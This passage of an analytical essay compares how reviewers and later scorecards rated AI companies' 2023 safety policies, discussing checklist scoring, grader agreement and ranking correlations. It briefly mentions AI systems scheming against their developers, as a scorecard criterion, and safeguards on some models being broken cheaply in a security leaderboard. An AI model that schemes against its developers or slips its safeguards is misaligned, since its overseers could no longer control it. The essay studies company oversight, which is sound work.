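Soares accepted the argument and moved Google DeepMind above Microsoft. The change did not affect the correlation with the Leverhulme scores, where the two companies had tied. He does not seem to have revised the rest of his text, which still puts Microsoft ahead, placing it near the bar of "making lip service" to the right ideals and dismissing Google DeepMind's policy as "low-content corporate platitudes".

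Gray also thought the documents covered two largely separate subjects. Security means keeping outsiders from stealing a company's models and data, while safe deployment means not releasing something that goes out of control or helps a customer do something terrible. The two need different skills. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most serious about deployment, but he doubted that either had security as impressive as Amazon's, at least for Amazon as a whole. Someone choosing where to store a dangerous model might reasonably rank the six companies differently from someone deciding whom to trust with a release, and a single score can't reflect both rankings.

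### Mowshowitz and the limits of a checklist

In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published some time after the summit, Mowshowitz mostly agreed with the Leverhulme ranking but put OpenAI clearly second. He suspected that the Leverhulme reviewers had ranked it lower because they scored individual points, while he, Soares and Gray judged each policy as a whole. He wrote that "Reality does not grade on a curve" and did not think that judging one answer at a time was the best method either.

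Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy a real document, meant to have consequences, and described the company's other answers as diplomatic writing for a conference. If he was right, the Leverhulme method gave most of its weight to the less important documents, because the eight areas other than scaling carried 70 of the 84 points. Those areas still matter, though, because a company with an excellent rule for stopping but poor security could still have its model stolen.

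He was harsher about the rest. He thought OpenAI had good principles but had made no commitments, and that Google DeepMind's plan was better than none but not binding. He criticised Meta for refusing even to promise that it would withhold the weights of a sufficiently capable model. He found "no content" in Inflection's response, which the other reviewers had skipped. That criticism is unfair, given the broad scope of Inflection's trial reward scheme.

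Mowshowitz also examined details of Anthropic's policy that a score out of two can't reflect. The policy covered what Anthropic would do if it discovered that a model already in use could pass a test for dangerous capabilities that the model was supposed to fail. Anthropic would stop adding new customers and check whether existing uses posed a serious risk. Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic instead to withdraw the model at once and serve customers the previous one before holding any meetings. Anthropic relied on its safety margin to make such an emergency unlikely, but an unexpected test result would also be a reason to doubt that margin. Both procedures could earn full marks for preparing to restrict a model, although Anthropic's would leave the public exposed for longer.

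Experts disagreed even about whether Anthropic had promised to stop training. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that nothing Anthropic might learn about a model would by itself make the company stop training. He said the policy only required certain security work first, which Anthropic could do whenever it liked. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, praised the policy for naming specific test results that would trigger stronger precautions. He put the chance that they would do this before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. He still wanted outside audits of Anthropic's security and independent oversight of changes to the policy.

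Christiano was right that the tests were concrete, at least for autonomy. But as Habryka pointed out, a company that finishes its security work early never has to pause at level 3, however capable its model turns out to be within that level. A checklist can record that a company promised to pause, but reviewers have to read the conditions to find out how often the promise would apply.

### Turning a menu into an exam

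Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues described the 42 practices as ones that companies "should be following". The UK Government had offered them only as options, and thought companies were best placed to decide which applied. It also thought some might prove undesirable. If so, a perfect score would be the wrong target, because a company that rejected an undesirable practice for good reasons would have lost two points.

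But the government had also published the guide so that readers could "understand, interpret and compare" the companies' policies, so comparing six companies against the list is a fair use of it. The letter grades are harder to justify, because a grade implies a pass mark and the government had set none. They are especially doubtful for Amazon, which may not have had a frontier model, and for Anthropic, which wrote its answers before the government published the guide.

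Almost immediately after the Leverhulme scores appeared, Mowshowitz introduced them under a heading that credited them to the UK, although the government had not graded any of the companies. The mistake is easy to make when a review's headline says that companies are "not meeting UK Government best practice".

So8res partly defended the reviewers, pointing out that they were only asking whether the policies satisfied the government's requests, not whether the policies were good. The reviewers called their work a rapid review and invited criticism of its method and results. They recommended tightening the vaguest practices in future editions of the guide, which would have made the scores more meaningful.

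### Long answers and unkept promises

There is little sign that longer documents scored higher, even though a company that writes more has more chances to mention each practice on a checklist. Google DeepMind wrote about 12,000 words and got 75%, while OpenAI wrote fewer than 3,000 and got 74%. Amazon wrote 7,000 words and got only 58%.

The reviewers described Amazon's response as "quite short", but it was more than twice as long as OpenAI's, so they may have meant that it had little relevant detail. They also took points off because Amazon did not mention model cards, although it was preparing something very similar for its Titan models. Companies that used the guide's vocabulary may have had an advantage over those that described the same thing in other words.

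A more damaging objection is that the scores measure promises rather than conduct. The reviewers judged how clearly each policy matched the practices, and they could not check in a few days whether a company did what it wrote. They singled out two areas as "excellent", and problems later emerged in both. Microsoft earned that praise for its security controls, but less than six months later an American government panel called its security culture inadequate. OpenAI earned it for safety research, but its most ambitious research team closed the following May without receiving the computing power it had been promised. Neither case proves that the reviewers misread the documents, but an accurate score for a document can still be a poor guide to how the company behaves.

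Gray thought such documents often contained little to evaluate unless a company rejected the government's questions or gave a plainly foolish answer. He and Soares both drew on the companies' records and other statements, which he thought any meaningful assessment would have to do. Using this outside evidence makes their rankings better informed but harder to check, because a reader can't separate what they found in the text from what they already believed.

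Soares wanted to replace the companies' own accounts with independent risk assessments. He proposed that a panel of actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, estimate the danger each company posed without counting the benefits it offered. Governments could use the estimates to decide whether a company should be allowed to continue. He added that, in principle, the company would pay a premium to the people it put at risk. The proposal addresses the problem of trusting what companies write, but actuaries usually work from long records of past accidents, and nobody has such a record for the disasters that worry Soares most. Their estimates might therefore differ so widely that the premium would depend mainly on which actuaries were chosen.

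### Later ways of scoring a policy

Later reviewers tried to grade the quality of a policy as well as its coverage. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete. With separate grades, a reviewer in 2023 could have given Anthropic a high mark for one quality and a low mark for another. The paper suggests applying the rubric through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Unlike outsiders answering a survey, auditors could look beyond the published text if the company allowed it.

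*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is much more detailed. It scores companies on 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and gives the criteria different weights. Each of its 780 scores comes with quotations from the company's framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage in dispute. The weights also avoid a repeat of 2023, when security accidentally counted for more than twice as much as labels, but people who worry about different dangers will choose different weights.

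Zach Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote the Leverhulme review, later built his own scorecard of AI companies. In a discussion titled *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he said that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. That is also a reasonable view of the 2023 scores, as long as nobody takes a one-point gap as evidence that two companies differ.

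## How reviewers scored later conduct

Nobody appears to have checked, practice by practice, whether the companies did what they wrote in their 2023 responses. Several groups have scored the companies' later conduct on overlapping subjects, though. Anthropic has stayed at or near the top of these rankings, and Meta towards the bottom of the companies that answered the British government. But most of the reviewers relied heavily on what the companies published about themselves, so their scores only partly measure conduct.

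Two of these reviews are the most useful here. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on evidence up to the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it does not cover OpenAI's later dismissal of three safety researchers or the later dispute over British access to Mythos 5.1. Together, the two reviews cover most of the nine policy areas, but unevenly.

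| Area of the 2023 responses | White House study | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Not covered | Four indicators on safety frameworks |
| Testing | Red teaming by staff and outsiders | Tests for dangerous abilities; outside testing |
| Reporting | Public reports; information for companies and governments | Incident reports; openness about how models should behave |
| Security | Three indicators on model weights | Weight security not assessed |
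| Vulnerability reports | Bounties | Bounties |
| Labels for AI-generated material | Images and sound | One indicator on watermarks |
| Research | Safety, privacy and child protection | Safety research and support for outside researchers |
| Misuse | Not covered directly | Partly, through safety benchmarks and checks on safeguards |
| Training data | Not covered | User privacy only |

### The White House commitments

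Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the commitments. The promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether a company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Public reporting has seven indicators, more than any other commitment.

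The researchers accepted only evidence that a company had deliberately published, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 363, or 75.6%. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time. Correcting for that gives a score of roughly 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Statisticians usually call that score moderate, while the paper describes the 75.6% as substantial agreement.

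The whole team discussed the other 117 scores, about seven for each company. OpenAI beat Anthropic by one indicator, so their order could easily have been reversed.

| Company | Overall | Red teaming | Information sharing | Weight security | Bounties | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
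| Google | 77% | 67% | 75% | 33% | 50% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 75% | 67% | 100% | 71% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 75% | 33% | 50% | 86% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 75% | 0% | 50% | 71% |
| Inflection | 37% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 43% |

The 16 companies averaged 53%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first seven, came last with 13%. Anthropic automatically got all four points for watermarking because it made no image or sound generators. Leaving watermarking out for every company would lower the scores of all seven companies in the table but would not change their order.

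Microsoft got no credit for outside red teaming, although it had told the British government that independent experts would test any highly capable model that Microsoft itself trained. It may not have broken this promise, since it may not yet have trained such a model.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. A small part of this gap arose because the rubric rewarded membership itself. Amazon, for example, got two points for joining the forum, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that discusses risks. Together, these points were worth seven percentage points.

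### What a zero for weight security means

Companies scored worst on weight security, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 on zero. One of the 11 is Palantir, which the researchers did not consider a frontier developer. Elsewhere in the paper they give Palantir full marks by default, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies on zero. No company that they actually assessed got all three points.

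A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have a fair reason to keep some security measures secret, and apart from public reporting, the White House commitments did not require them to publish proof. METR found weight security in 11 of the safety policies it compared, so companies seem much more willing to promise weight security than to describe how they provide it.

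Meta's zero is odd because the company wrote in its 2023 response that only staff who needed unreleased frontier weights could access them, and that it monitored for insider threats. Those statements closely match two of the three indicators. The researchers may have missed them or found them not detailed enough. They also judged weight security by each company's flagship model, and anyone could download Meta's, so a promise about unreleased weights may not have counted.

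The rule about evidence also lowered Google's score. Google had reportedly given the British institute access to a model by mid-2024, but it got no point for sharing information with governments because press reports did not count.

In other places the researchers scored generously, giving credit for a helpful step even when a company did something contradictory elsewhere, so a company could score well while breaking a related promise. For example, OpenAI got its point for advancing safety research because it had written the Preparedness Framework, which it published about five months before dissolving its Superalignment team.

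### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index about twice a year. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collect the evidence, and seven outside volunteer experts give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

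The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers only four of the seven companies from 2023. It omits Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection because it concentrates on companies with the most capable models. The table compares the July 2026 grades with those in the December 2025 edition.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B to C+ | B to C+ | C+ to C+ | D to D+ |
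| Current harms | C+ to B- | C- to C | C to C | D+ to D- |
| Safety frameworks | C+ to B- | C+ to C+ | C+ to C | D+ to C- |
| Existential safety | D to D+ | D to D+ | D to D | F to F |
| Governance and accountability | B- to B | C+ to C | C- to C- | D to D+ |
| Information sharing | A- to B+ | B to B- | C to B- | D- to D+ |
| Overall | C+ to C+ | C+ to C | C to C | D to D+ |
| Overall score (A+ is 4.3) | 2.67 to 2.66 | 2.31 to 2.28 | 2.08 to 2.01 | 1.10 to 1.32 |

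OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03, from just above the boundary to just below it. A change that small could easily have come from the different mix of graders, since two of the eight earlier graders had left and one new one had joined. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the experts disagreed.

Strangely, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose in the period when it withdrew its promise to pause. One grader wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Others praised the new policy's detail and its provision for outside reviews. Both comments are reasonable, but when the scores were averaged, a better-documented policy with a weaker promise received a higher grade. The comments are therefore a better guide than the B- for readers who mainly want to know whether Anthropic would pause.

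The panel found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. The panel also found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that developers had paid some outside testers, including some of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. No other company explained how its outside tests related to internal use, so OpenAI drew criticism partly because it had been more open.

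The index has also moved further from the subjects covered in 2023. Two new indicators cover major safety incidents and military use, which were not separate areas in the government guide. Meta's lower grade for current harms may partly reflect this change, since one grader cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. The lower grade is therefore weak evidence that Meta departed from what it wrote in its response.

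### Scores for plans and scores for attacks

AI Lab Watch (2025), built by Zach Stein-Perlman, is one of the few later scorecards to include Microsoft. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5% and Microsoft 3%. The 2023 review by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had given Microsoft 75%.

The two scores are compatible because they measure different things. The earlier one measured how well Microsoft's document matched a list that included ordinary good practice, such as staff screening. The later one gives 21% of its weight to preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers and 12% to preparing for extreme security, and Microsoft scored 2% and 0% on those. For the same reason, Anthropic's fall from 82% to 27% does not mean that the company became less careful.

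SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, scores only written safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers gave Anthropic the highest score of 12 companies, 34%, and the median was 18%. They calculated that a company could reach 54%, three times the median, just by writing the best existing commitment on every criterion into its framework.

A more direct method is to attack the models. The research group FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's could each be broken for under $300. A company can't improve its result on such a test by publishing another policy. But the method only works for things outsiders can attack, and they can't test how a company would behave if its own rules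 required it to stop training.

### Points for publishing

Under most of these systems, a company can gain points without becoming any safer. In the White House study, for example, Meta could gain all three points for model weight security by publishing convincing descriptions of measures it already had. That would raise its overall score from 67% to 77%, level with Google's.

SaferAI gave Google DeepMind twice Meta's score in October 2024, but Meta had overtaken it by July 2025, Semafor reported. Meta had published its first safety framework in between, which may explain the change. Writing the framework was a real improvement on leaving the British government's question unanswered, but the new score could not show whether Meta followed it.

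The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey. Meta answered in 2026 after not answering for the previous edition, and its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+. xAI stopped answering, and its grade fell from C to D. The survey was one of ten indicators in that domain, so it probably explains only part of either change. The institute also advises each company on how to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice is to publish documents, such as whistleblowing policies, but Anthropic's includes restoring its promise to pause, which could be very expensive to keep.

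Rewarding companies for publishing still makes sense up to a point, because once a company has described a safeguard, employees, journalists and regulators can look for evidence that it exists. Wang and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies to report, six months after making a commitment, what they did to meet each part of it. Such reports would also have made the 2023 responses much easier to assess.

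The people who run the scorecards have their own interests. Wang and colleagues worked at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. One was on a Stanford fellowship and had a role in the EU's codes of practice for AI, which the paper describes as unrelated. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised. Another covers companies' approach to safety regulation, and one of the graders, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that lobbies for such regulation.

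These interests could make the institute's grades harsher overall, but they don't obviously favour one leading company over another. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and his company xAI received an F. The institute publishes its evidence, so a company that disputes a grade can point to what the panel overlooked.

### Has the order changed since 2023?

The table ranks only the six companies that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored in 2023. The correlations are again Spearman's, so 1 means that two rankings put the companies in the same order.

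| Company | 2023 review | White House study | AI Lab Watch | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Joint 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Microsoft | Joint 2 | 4 | 5 | Not graded |
| OpenAI | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Amazon | 5 | Joint 5 | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 6 | Joint 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Correlation with the 2023 review | | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Random orders that match at least as well | | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 6 |

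None of these correlations is statistically convincing. The AI Safety Index has the highest, but it includes only four of the companies. Four companies can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24.

The correlations also depend heavily on single companies. OpenAI rose from fourth in 2023 to first in the White House study, and without OpenAI the correlation between those two rankings would be 0.95. If OpenAI had scored one more point in 2023, it would have tied for second, and the correlation would be 0.81. In AI Lab Watch, Microsoft changed position, while the other four companies stayed in the same order as in 2023.

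Nate Soares's 2023 ranking, which he based on a quick reading and his wider knowledge of the companies, matches the later results better than the 42-point checklist does. Its correlations with the three later rankings are 0.93, 0.80 and 1. This is mainly because he put OpenAI second and Microsoft fourth. Two companies are too few to establish that an informed overall judgement predicts conduct better than a checklist. Soares may also have valued the same things as the people who made the later scorecards.

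The later rankings are not independent of one another either. Stein-Perlman worked on both the 2023 review and AI Lab Watch. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and uses AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. If one group misjudges a company, another can repeat the mistake, and their agreement can look like independent confirmation.

Anthropic's high ranking and Meta's low ranking are the most reliable findings, because they recur across different questions and kinds of evidence. Whether Google DeepMind or OpenAI ranks higher depends on the reviewer. There is much less evidence about Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, which are not in the newest index.
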